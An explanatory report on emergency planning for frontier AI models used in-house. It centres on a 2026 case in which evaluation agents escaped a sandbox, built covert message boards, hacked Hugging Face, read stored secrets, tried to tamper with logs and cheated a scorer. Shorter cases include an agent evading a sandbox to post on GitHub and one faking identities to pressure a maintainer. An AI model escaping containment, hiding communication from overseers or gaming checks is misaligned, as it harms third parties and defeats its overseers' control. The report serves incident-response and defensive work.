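# Emergency response plans for failures of AI models used inside the companies that build them

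## What an emergency plan for in-house models has to cover

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, usually put each new one to work on their own research and programming before they sell it. Some models never go on sale. An emergency response plan for a model used in-house sets out who will do what if staff discover that it is misbehaving, if someone steals it, or if its research moves too fast for people to check.

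This kind of use is usually called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses a narrower definition that covers only systems already doing useful work, which excludes tools still in development. An emergency plan needs the broader definition, covering training and evaluation as well as research and coding, because a model being tested can already run code and reach networks. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its models escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports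 that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

The period before release can be long. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and its speech model Voice Engine for more than a year. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face activity, so a safety process that starts at launch would not have covered it.

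### Why a model can do harm before release

Customers reach a model through a narrow, metered interface. According to Kwon and Casper, the same model used inside the company may read the private codebase, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Employees may be able to rewrite its standing instructions. It also often has fewer safeguards. Researchers work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and testers switch off protective filters to measure a model's full capabilities. Stix and colleagues add that a company has commercial reasons to make a product safe and reliable for its customers, but weaker ones to do the same for a tool that only its staff will use.

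Outsiders see very little of in-house models. When a model is released, users complain about it, academics test it, journalists write about it and competitors scrutinize it. An in-house model gets none of this outside attention, so regulators know little more than what the company decides to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors are stationed on site and watch the monitoring data in real time.

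In-house models also help to build their successors. Kwon and Casper cite statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's code and that its model Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". OpenAI aims to build a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. A fault in a current model can therefore spread to its successor and to the software that trains and monitors both.

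Much of this was guesswork when Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025, as they admitted, because no public evidence showed what permissions in-house models had. The incidents of 2026 have provided some evidence. By August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* stated as fact that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities.

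### Three kinds of emergency

Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims or methods that its developers did not intend and would not approve. A company can discover it during ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an in-house model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff had it work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The contest's rules asked for entries on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at this barrier, but this one spent an hour finding a way out and posted its entry on GitHub.

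After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model. Its staff wrote new tests based on the failures they had seen, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. Then they restored limited access. They had also closed the GitHub posting quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it. The content was harmless, but if it had been dangerous, stopping the model would not have undone its release.

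The second emergency is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. Hackers working for a foreign state might break into a company's network and copy its best unreleased model, along with notes on how the company trained it. If they took a helpful-only version, they would not have to remove its refusals. Revoking every password the company has issued would not stop the thieves from running their copy.

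In a related case in April 2026, outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release. They reportedly guessed where the company had put it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*). *Closing the AI Security Gap* traces the breach to access Anthropic had given a contractor. The reports describe use of the model, not theft of its weights. The difference matters greatly to the people responding because a company can still cut off a user.

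The companies probably could not keep out a more serious intruder. Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Level 3 should stop criminals but not a capable state. Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That is a fair reason to question the exact grade, but it does little to weaken the conclusion, because Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 had already put state attackers with novel methods outside the scope of its safeguards.

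Automated research can move faster than people can supervise it, even if no single act is alarming. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company's previous model made its AI research two to three times faster, and early estimates suggest the new one will make it ten times faster. Tests suggest that the new model is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. The company is unsure of its safeguards but uses the model anyway because it fears that a less careful rival will do so first. Soon the model is suggesting better ways to confine it and to detect deception in AI systems, and the scientists do not always understand why the suggestions work. A few employees are worried but don't know whom in government to call.

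The scenario is fictional, and Wasil and colleagues claim only that it is plausible, but a company that relies on its own model for AI research is now easy to imagine. The scenario also shows how the emergencies can overlap. The company's safety teams fear that the model may soon break out and copy itself to an outside data centre, which would combine misalignment with escaped weights. So one plan with several branches will work better than separate plans in three departments.

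### The response cycle, and where in-house models strain it

Cybersecurity teams have long followed a cycle of preparation, detection, containment, investigation, recovery and learning. Writers on AI have mostly borrowed it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) condenses it into four stages for models already on the market. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) arranges similar measures under the four phases of Chinese emergency management, and lists suspending both internal and public access to a dangerous model under "response and rescue".

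OpenAI's pause of its long-running model went through the whole response cycle on a small scale. The company had prepared by limiting and monitoring the trial, which allowed staff to detect the bad behaviour. The pause contained it. The investigation found, among other things, that models got worse at remembering their instructions over long sessions. Retraining and new monitoring allowed a partial recovery, and new tests let OpenAI apply what it had learned to later models. The case was easy in one respect, because the model did not, as far as OpenAI has reported, interfere with the response.

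Unlike ordinary software, a capable model may work out that it is being tested and change its behaviour to suit. Stix and colleagues use the word "scheming" for systems that pursue misaligned goals covertly and strategically, and they cite controlled experiments in which models slipped subtle errors into their answers and tried to disable their oversight. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that agents, meaning models set up to act with tools over many steps, had reasoned at length about how they would be graded in the test. Reasoning about a grader is not the same as outwitting an investigator, but it is close enough that a company whose models can read its chat channels and code should have somewhere to coordinate its response that the models can't read.

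The company also has fewer ways to find out that an in-house model has failed. In a worked example from O'Brien and colleagues, the company learns of the problem from investigative journalists, but no such outsiders are watching an in-house model. Containment also disrupts the company in a different way, because the users it has to cut off are its own researchers.

Recovery, which normally means going back to the last state that everyone trusts, is harder still. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, includes rollback to known-safe checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) among the tools that developers could build. But it can be hard to tell which checkpoint is safe. Kwon and Casper observe that companies can keep adjusting in-house systems, connecting them to each other and branching off new versions, without the stops that a release schedule imposes. If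 the suspect model wrote much of the company's code, replacing it with an older model leaves that code in place. It also leaves in place any derivative models, which are those trained from the suspect model's weights or outputs. Stix and colleagues warn that a scheming model used in research could plant hidden flaws in its successors, and that these would be hard to find without looking for them.

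The plan also has to cover which people and AI systems will carry out the response. After the July incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to review its models' recorded reasoning, as the volume of material left little alternative. If engineers normally read logs, write fixes and sort alerts with the help of the model they want to suspend, suspending it will slow their response, so they will be tempted to delay. The preparation stage therefore has to provide a fallback, perhaps an older model that staff have better reason to trust, and enough people who can do the essential work by hand.

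### How a plan differs from prevention

Prevention includes evaluating a model before it goes into use, restricting which staff may use it, and limiting what it may access. An emergency plan covers what to do when one of these measures fails. For example, if only a vetted team may run a model, the plan names a person who can cut off that team's access at any hour, and a deputy in case that person can't be reached.

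A company needs both good prevention and an emergency plan. OpenAI learned from its long-running model that no fixed set of tests anticipates every behaviour, so a company also needs to be able to pause or roll back a model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that safety engineers prefer designing out a hazard to responding to an accident. Putting prevention first matters a great deal for stolen weights, because so little of the damage can be reversed.

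A safety case is a structured argument, made before a model goes into use, that the model will not cause a catastrophe in that particular setting. Stix and colleagues propose that companies treat anything that invalidates the safety case, or weakens a claim in it, as an incident that should trigger the emergency plan. This is useful because it makes the company write down what it is relying on while it still has time to think.

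### Where the idea came from

O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2023 about released models that a company serves through an interface it controls. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues examined whether US federal agencies could detect and respond to a sudden AI threat to national security. They found gaps and recommended a dedicated emergency unit, a hotline staffed by relevant experts, resident inspectors inside AI companies, and preparedness plans with agreed triggers and regular drills.

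*AI Behind Closed Doors* applied the question to models used inside the company. It argues that because AI researchers are a frontier company's scarcest and most valuable labour, a model that can do their work may be worth more in-house than on the market, where rivals could use it too. Companies may therefore keep their best models back and use them to build better ones, in a loop that speeds up as the models take over more of the work. Stix and colleagues see two dangers in this. People could lose control if a scheming model does the research and nobody notices, or a handful of people in command of such models could gather enough power to threaten democratic government. Companies still release models, and in August 2026 OpenAI was preparing its next one, Astra. But some powerful models do stay in-house, which is all the argument requires.

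Most of the report's recommendations are preventive. Companies would extend their published safety policies to cover internal use, including tests for scheming before staff get access to a model. They would write down who may use each model and for what. An internal team would run the tests and apply the restrictions, and a separate board, preferably made up of outsiders, would decide whether the model can be used. Cleared staff and selected government agencies would receive the test results and the rules.

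The last recommendation, for "disaster resilience plans", bears directly on emergencies. Companies would draw up these plans with governments and outside experts, settling in advance who holds which powers and where to intervene to stop a failure from spreading. Ideally, a government agency would keep the plan and have authority to investigate the causes and ask for remedies. The proposal is short and does not specify what evidence should justify stopping a model, who gives the order, or how to bring the model back into use. A plan held by an agency also cannot replace one held by the company, because in the first hours only the company's own staff can revoke a model's permissions.

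Progress since then has been modest. *AI Security Priorities* found in July 2026 that response practices were fragmented and sometimes improvised, and called for playbooks tested in exercises. The following month, after the break-in, OpenAI made incident response one of the four pillars of its action plan.

### The parts of a complete plan

A company that wanted to be ready for all three emergencies would need:

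1. Triggers, which are observations agreed in advance that set a defined response in motion, and a named incident commander who may order a stop.
2. Procedures for suspending a model, rolling back to an earlier one, locking the suspect weights away, and deciding when the model may return.
3. A method for investigating a misaligned model, including the code it wrote and the models that descend from it.
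4. A separate procedure for stolen or leaked weights, which the company can no longer switch off.
5. A way to slow or halt automated research when the people supervising it fall behind.
6. A list of the authorities and affected companies to notify, with deadlines, and a decision on what to tell the public.
7. Arrangements with governments, made beforehand, for help that a company cannot provide for itself.
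8. Rehearsals, both around a table and on live systems, with some standard for judging whether the plan works.

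## How OpenAI responded when its agents broke into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face is probably the best-documented case so far of a company having to contain its own model. OpenAI had security monitoring and staff on call, and some employees had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. It still did not begin its main response until July 19, 2026, six days after Hugging Face had forced the agents out of its systems.

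OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, with the usual safeguards off. Agents that got stuck used flaws in an internal server that supplies software packages to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then looked for the answers at Hugging Face. Using login credentials they found exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, they ran code on 41 of its production machines and copied four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent did most of this, but OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

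Nearly everything known about the response comes from OpenAI, mainly its technical report of August 26. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a study the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR (2026) also listed OpenAI's investigation process and planned repairs as out of scope. The study is therefore not enough to judge whether OpenAI's staff made good decisions.

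The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on the package server. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time an OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access. |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator control of the server. |
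| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff link it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 4–5 | The server fails under the agents' traffic. Responders discover the compromise and take the server offline. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and rebuild their message board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents operate inside Hugging Face until its security team cuts them off. |
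| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | A new alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03. Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the two incidents, informs Hugging Face and starts wider containment. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |
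| July 23 | By this date staff have reported the research model's family shut down. |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference (running the model) for the research model and its derivatives. |
| July 29 | Staff find one more checkpoint from the family and shut it down. |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report. Its largest planned training run is still on hold. |

### Warnings in May, June and July

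In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents accessing the internet where OpenAI had forbidden it. Agents first gained this forbidden access on May 26, 54 days before the alert that set off the full response. OpenAI has not described how the team responded. It has conceded that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

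Agents were already doing more than leaving notes for each other in a file store, which may look like a curiosity, especially to researchers used to odd behaviour from models in training. Also on May 26, agents working on an unrelated task used other people's exposed access tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for their web traffic. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Still, it happened 46 days before the break-in, and a team that followed up the May sighting might have found it. The 54-day gap suggests that staff who saw strange behaviour had no dependable way to report it to the people who could stop a run.

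On June 27, a security tool alerted responders to scanning inside the research network, and they traced it to ExploitGym. They also worked out that agents were using the package server to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. Although responders had identified most of the problem, the on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation.

OpenAI has not published their reasons, though some are easy to guess. ExploitGym tests models on attacking software, so hostile-looking traffic would not have surprised anyone, and the staff probably believed that the test environment was sealed. But agents had taken administrator control of the package server the evening before. Responders did not discover this until July 5, after the agents had held control for almost nine days. They found out because the agents had sent the server so much traffic that it stopped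 working.

The detection tool raised an alert on June 27 and staff correctly identified where the activity was coming from, so weak detection can't explain the 22 days that passed before the July 19 alert. Staff lacked a rule that unauthorised communication between agents was serious enough to stop a run even if it had not yet caused any damage. Stopping ExploitGym on June 27 might not have ended the activity, since agents in training runs had also used the message board, but it would have given staff a reason to examine the server two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face.

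The response on July 5 was good by the usual standards of computer security. Staff opened an incident at 19:50, took the server offline, preserved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 the next morning. The company also reported the flaw to the server's developer. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

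OpenAI had fixed the server but had not changed the model, which it had trained during the weeks when the message board and the back door to the internet were open. Wiping the server deleted the messages, but the model kept whatever it had learned about leaving and looking for them. OpenAI's later timeline records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server on July 6, before the evaluations had resumed. Within about a day of the restart on July 7, agents were back on the internet by a different route, and by the afternoon of July 8 they had a new message board.

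Two days is a reasonable time to patch a server, but it was too short to find out why a model had spent more than a week attacking one. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI acknowledges that it first understood the break-in primarily as a security issue, and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Its staff appear to have made the same mistake on July 5, treating the agents like an outside intruder who could be kept out by securing the system. But the agents were OpenAI's own workloads, and the company restarted them.

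### Hugging Face detects the attack

The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 on Saturday, July 11. Their last recorded action came just under 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, July 13, after the company's security team had cut network access.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a system in which language models sort security alerts and look for connections between them. Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline on July 27. A summary by noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), reports that several security tools had detected the attack but that the alerts did not rise in severity as they should have. Nobody connected the alerts while the attack was running. This seems to conflict with a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after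 detecting it, which would put detection at about the first day. Perhaps staff knew early on that something was wrong and needed the rest of the weekend to see how far the attack went. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

The attack was hard to follow because it involved so many actions. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted at length in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian, 2026), covers about 17,600 of them. Most failed, which hid the few that succeeded. Hugging Face's staff could not reconstruct so many steps by hand, so they gave the logs to AI models.

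Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face estimates that the work took hours instead of the usual days, and it advises other companies to have such a model tested and ready before they need it. A frontier developer would not face the same refusals, because it can remove the safeguards from its own models, but the companies that its models attack might.

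According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered by decoding the agents' traffic. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials found by that search, many stolen ones would have kept working, but it had begun to replace others as a precaution. It also closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, hired outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement.

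On July 16, three days after the attack ended, Hugging Face said publicly that an autonomous system of AI agents had run the attack from end to end. It said it did not know which model the agents used.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. It apparently did not ask whether the attacking agents might be its own, although it was running agents with reduced safeguards on a hacking test and had found them in control of one of its servers less than two weeks before. Searching its records for traffic to Hugging Face might have answered that question the same day. OpenAI later used such records to reconstruct the agents' movements to the minute. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to discover its own role, which shows that it first thought of itself as a possible victim. An emergency plan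 could correct for this with little effort by having staff check their own agents whenever someone reports an AI attack of unknown origin.

After July 13, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, and on July 19 the monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the package server's credentials. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different research model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra. They had found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator access. The stolen keys were still there because nobody had noticed the July 13 compromise.

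Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from a company store, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. One agent completed its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began. At Hugging Face, the agents had gone from running code on a single machine to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours, so a response time that would be respectable for a human intruder on a Sunday was slow for these agents.

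Several events in this incident fell on weekends. June 27 was a Saturday, July 5 and July 19 were Sundays, and the agents got into Hugging Face on a Saturday. This may be coincidence, but agents keep running on weekends, when a company's most senior staff are usually off, so the response plan has to work with whoever is on call.

OpenAI discovered the connection while cleaning up. On July 20 its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them, which Willison (2026) calls his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. If it already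 had that evidence on July 17, the two companies could have made the connection in their first conversation.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's report, counts roughly ten days from the intrusion to OpenAI's confirmation. By OpenAI's own dates, it was nine days, from July 11 to July 20. Most of the delay came from OpenAI not knowing that its agents had broken in, so notifying Hugging Face sooner would have required faster detection. Once OpenAI had the evidence, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after.

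### Containment, from July 20 to July 29

In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six groups of running programs that the agents had created. They disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made for themselves. On the same day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut research workloads off from the package server, which it later removed from that environment. It also initially denied those workloads all outbound network access. Staff began to rebuild the compromised cluster from scratch.

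These measures went much further than those of July 5. They dealt with the possibility that the agents still had a way in that nobody had found, which was reasonable to assume because they had already made 22 administrator accounts. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the new restrictions came "at the cost of research velocity".

OpenAI took longer to stop the model than to stop the test. By July 23 staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, and they had locked the weights. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the research model and its derivatives. It has not explained how the two steps relate. Some work on the model may have continued after July 23, or the later order may have covered more. Either way, it took OpenAI five days after learning that its agents were responsible to be able to say that it had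 stopped the research model and all its derivatives.

On July 28 OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day staff found another checkpoint from the same family that was getting little traffic, and shut it down. The announcement may have been accurate, since it concerned only the prototype. But the discovery came ten days after the alert and six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down, so in the meantime they would have believed that the quarantine was complete. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had no complete list of where copies and variants of the model were running, which made a checkpoint with few users easy to overlook.

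After the incident, OpenAI began building tools that can find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or test. If it had already had these tools, it would have needed less time to be sure that everything had stopped.

### What OpenAI told the public

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI announced the breach on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI published before it had finished investigating because, it said, it wanted to help defenders understand what models could now do. It therefore had to clarify some points later. Its first statement mentioned an "even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like a forthcoming product. A week later OpenAI corrected that impression. It also disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other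 services during the incident.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed that OpenAI had acted without malice, but on July 25 he called for "radical transparency". He asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported. When Hugging Face published its technical timeline two days later, OpenAI had released nothing comparable, a contrast Forlini (2026) drew in the headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

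OpenAI presented a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference on August 5 and published its technical report three weeks later, 36 days after the first disclosure. It disclosed the signals it had missed in May and June only in these later accounts. Some delay is to be expected, because a company has to search months of records to find out what it missed. But anyone judging OpenAI's response in July could not have known that staff had seen the message board in May.

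In September, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI promised a framework within weeks for reporting misaligned behaviour. In late July, the company had said publicly that it knew of no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face compromise. The wiki posts do not contradict that statement, because writing on an abandoned website is much less severe, but it gave readers little reason to suspect that the posts existed.

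### Whether better monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This monitoring uses AI to check models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, for signs of misbehaviour.

Part of this is easy to believe. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that its plan was "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead, while another called what it saw "clearly infrastructure hacking" and refused to join in. OpenAI also didn't need to invent anything new. Before July it was already using monitors of this kind on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it had not run them on these evaluations.

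But OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, and it was assessing its own repairs. It tuned the monitors used in its investigation to recognise the behaviours found in this incident. If the system now in use has the same tuning, it would be expected to catch this case, and that is weaker evidence that it would catch a different one. Agents were on the internet by July 8, and on July 9 they took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. If the page had come only a little more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, it would have been too late to keep the agents inside the sandbox or away from that application.

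Responders received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied in June and the alert had counted as severe, the evaluation would probably have stopped. The estimate that monitoring would have given a day's warning depends at least as much on the new rule as on the new monitors.

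### The pause in training

OpenAI also paused work on models unrelated to the break-in. In August it disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for success. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them with simulated attacks, and it moved staff to security, safety and alignment.

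Pausing this stage in particular made sense. Investigators reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the model had probed its surroundings for forbidden shortcuts more and more often as training went on. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, also rose sharply. Some of the shortcuts had earned rewards, so training had taught the model to take more of them, and better sandboxes would not have changed that. The next models might have picked up the same habits if they had been trained the same way.

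The break-in was one of several reasons for the pause. OpenAI attributed its new safeguards to the break-in and, separately, to the abilities of Astra, which it thought might reach the company's "critical" level for hacking. The newsletter thezvi argues that misalignment in the models was perhaps the main cause, and quotes OpenAI as saying that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These explanations are compatible, but they make it hard to say how long OpenAI would have paused because of the break-in alone.

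OpenAI said the engineering time spent and the delays to research were significant, but gave no figures. By August 26, some research was slowly restarting under the new controls, and some was waiting for further upgrades. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and test the safeguards.

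## Setting triggers and deciding who may stop a model

OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the evaluation on June 27, apparently with no rule to guide them. A company that sets a trigger makes most of such a decision in advance, so the person on call only has to check whether the agreed observation is real.

A trigger needs five parts. The observation is an event that a person or program can see, such as an agent in a sealed test receiving a reply from an outside address. The evidence is the amount of proof staff need before they act, which might be a single entry in a firewall log. The severity level determines who is called. The response includes both an action and its scope, because pausing one session is very different from pausing every run of a model. The time limit sets how long staff may spend checking and what happens if they run out of time.

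"Escalate if the model shows signs of scheming" is a poor trigger because an engineer on call at night can't check for scheming. Investigators might need to read logs for weeks before concluding that a model is scheming. The instruction also doesn't specify who should be told, what they should do or by when.

The triggers below are invented, for a company with three severity levels.

| Observation | Evidence needed | Level | Response | Time limit |
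|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's written reasoning mentions looking for a way around a restriction | One monitor alert | 1 | The run's owner and an alignment specialist review it | Next working day |
| Agents on separate tasks exchange messages through an unapproved channel | The messages themselves | 2 | Pause the runs involved and search for others | 30 minutes |
| Another company reports an AI attack of unknown origin | The report | 2 | Search outgoing traffic for the victim's addresses | 4 hours |
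| A sealed test exchanges data with an outside address | One network record | 3 | Pause every run in that environment and page the incident commander | Automatic |
| An agent uses a decoy password that no task requires | One use | 3 | Pause the run, revoke its credentials and page the incident commander | Automatic |

A level 3 trigger leads to a much stronger response than a level 1 trigger but needs no more proof. By the time staff are certain that an agent has left a sealed test, it may have been out for hours. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* applies the same reasoning in its eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs attention from other countries. Under these criteria, the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control leads to escalation at once, before anyone has confirmed harm, because the time for intervening is short.

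A company also needs triggers for research that moves too fast for its supervisors to follow, and it must report incidents that meet legal thresholds. It still needs a separate rule for stopping a model that is currently misbehaving.

### Behaviour, security signals and harm

A trigger can be based on a model's behavior, what security tools record, or damage. OpenAI had a warning of each type, in that order, before the July break-in: the message board in May, the scanning alert in June and the server failure in early July.

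Behaviour gave the longest warning but is the hardest to judge. OpenAI trains some agents to work together, so it does not regard communication between them as a problem in itself. The messages mattered because agents on separate tasks were using a channel that nobody had approved. A behaviour trigger is therefore easier to apply if staff have written down which agents may talk to each other and through which tool. Unauthorised communication can also rise during training, as it did at OpenAI, so a company could act when the rate doubles between one checkpoint and the next, even if no single message looks serious.

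Security records such as firewall logs are firmer evidence because they do not depend on anyone's interpretation of a model's intentions. Hostile traffic is normal in a hacking test, so the trigger there should be hostile traffic to systems outside the test.

The records also have to be out of the agents' reach, because a clean log on a server proves very little if an agent has administrator control of that server. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part in the July activity. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs.

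Harm is the hardest signal to dispute, but it comes late and the company may never hear of it. At the end of July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. The earliest was in April, so a company that waited for complaints would have left those evaluations running for three months. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), software published by one of the models ran on fifteen machines belonging to people unconnected with the test.

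This is a reason to respond mildly to a model's behaviour, for example by pausing a single agent, and to stop the model automatically when a security record leaves little doubt. Plans still need separate triggers for harm, because the other signals can fail.

### Could an engineer use the published scales?

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) found no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response to loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably constrain or stop an AI system. It also found no consistent approach to escalation in the safety frameworks that companies had published. It recommended that developers write well-defined escalation protocols and train staff to use them. Officials and experts who took part in European crisis exercises listed escalation thresholds agreed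 in advance among their priorities, according to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

Two scales have appeared since. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, borrowed a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of the wrong goal) and drift in a model's behaviour over time. They then define six warning levels:

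- Level 0: systems operate normally, with none of the indicators.
- Level 1: indicators appear only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- Level 3: incidents form a consistent pattern across deployments, or two or more indicators appear together in one system.
- Level 4: incidents are widespread, three or more indicators converge in a single case, and there is evidence of concealment and measurable harm.
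- Level 5: control has fundamentally failed, corrective measures do not work, and harm is occurring at scale.

IST applied its scale in August 2026 and rated the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents at Level 2. It gave the same rating to a case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where an agent in a cyber test had invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. IST reasoned that the incidents had moved from tests into real systems and that all involved unauthorised resource acquisition.

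That rating is hard to reconcile with the published definitions. IST identified two indicators in the OpenAI case, which on a plain reading is enough for Level 3. It identified three in the AISI case, which might reach Level 4, depending on whether that level requires all its listed conditions at once. If the organisation that wrote the scale can spend weeks on a rating and still differ from its own definitions by a level or two, an engineer with ten minutes to decide would do no better.

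Even a correct rating would not help that engineer much, because the levels come with no instructions. They describe how far a problem has spread across the industry, and an engineer dealing with one agent in a sandbox cannot see most of that. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, and that at the highest levels the time between detection and action may be too short to contain them.

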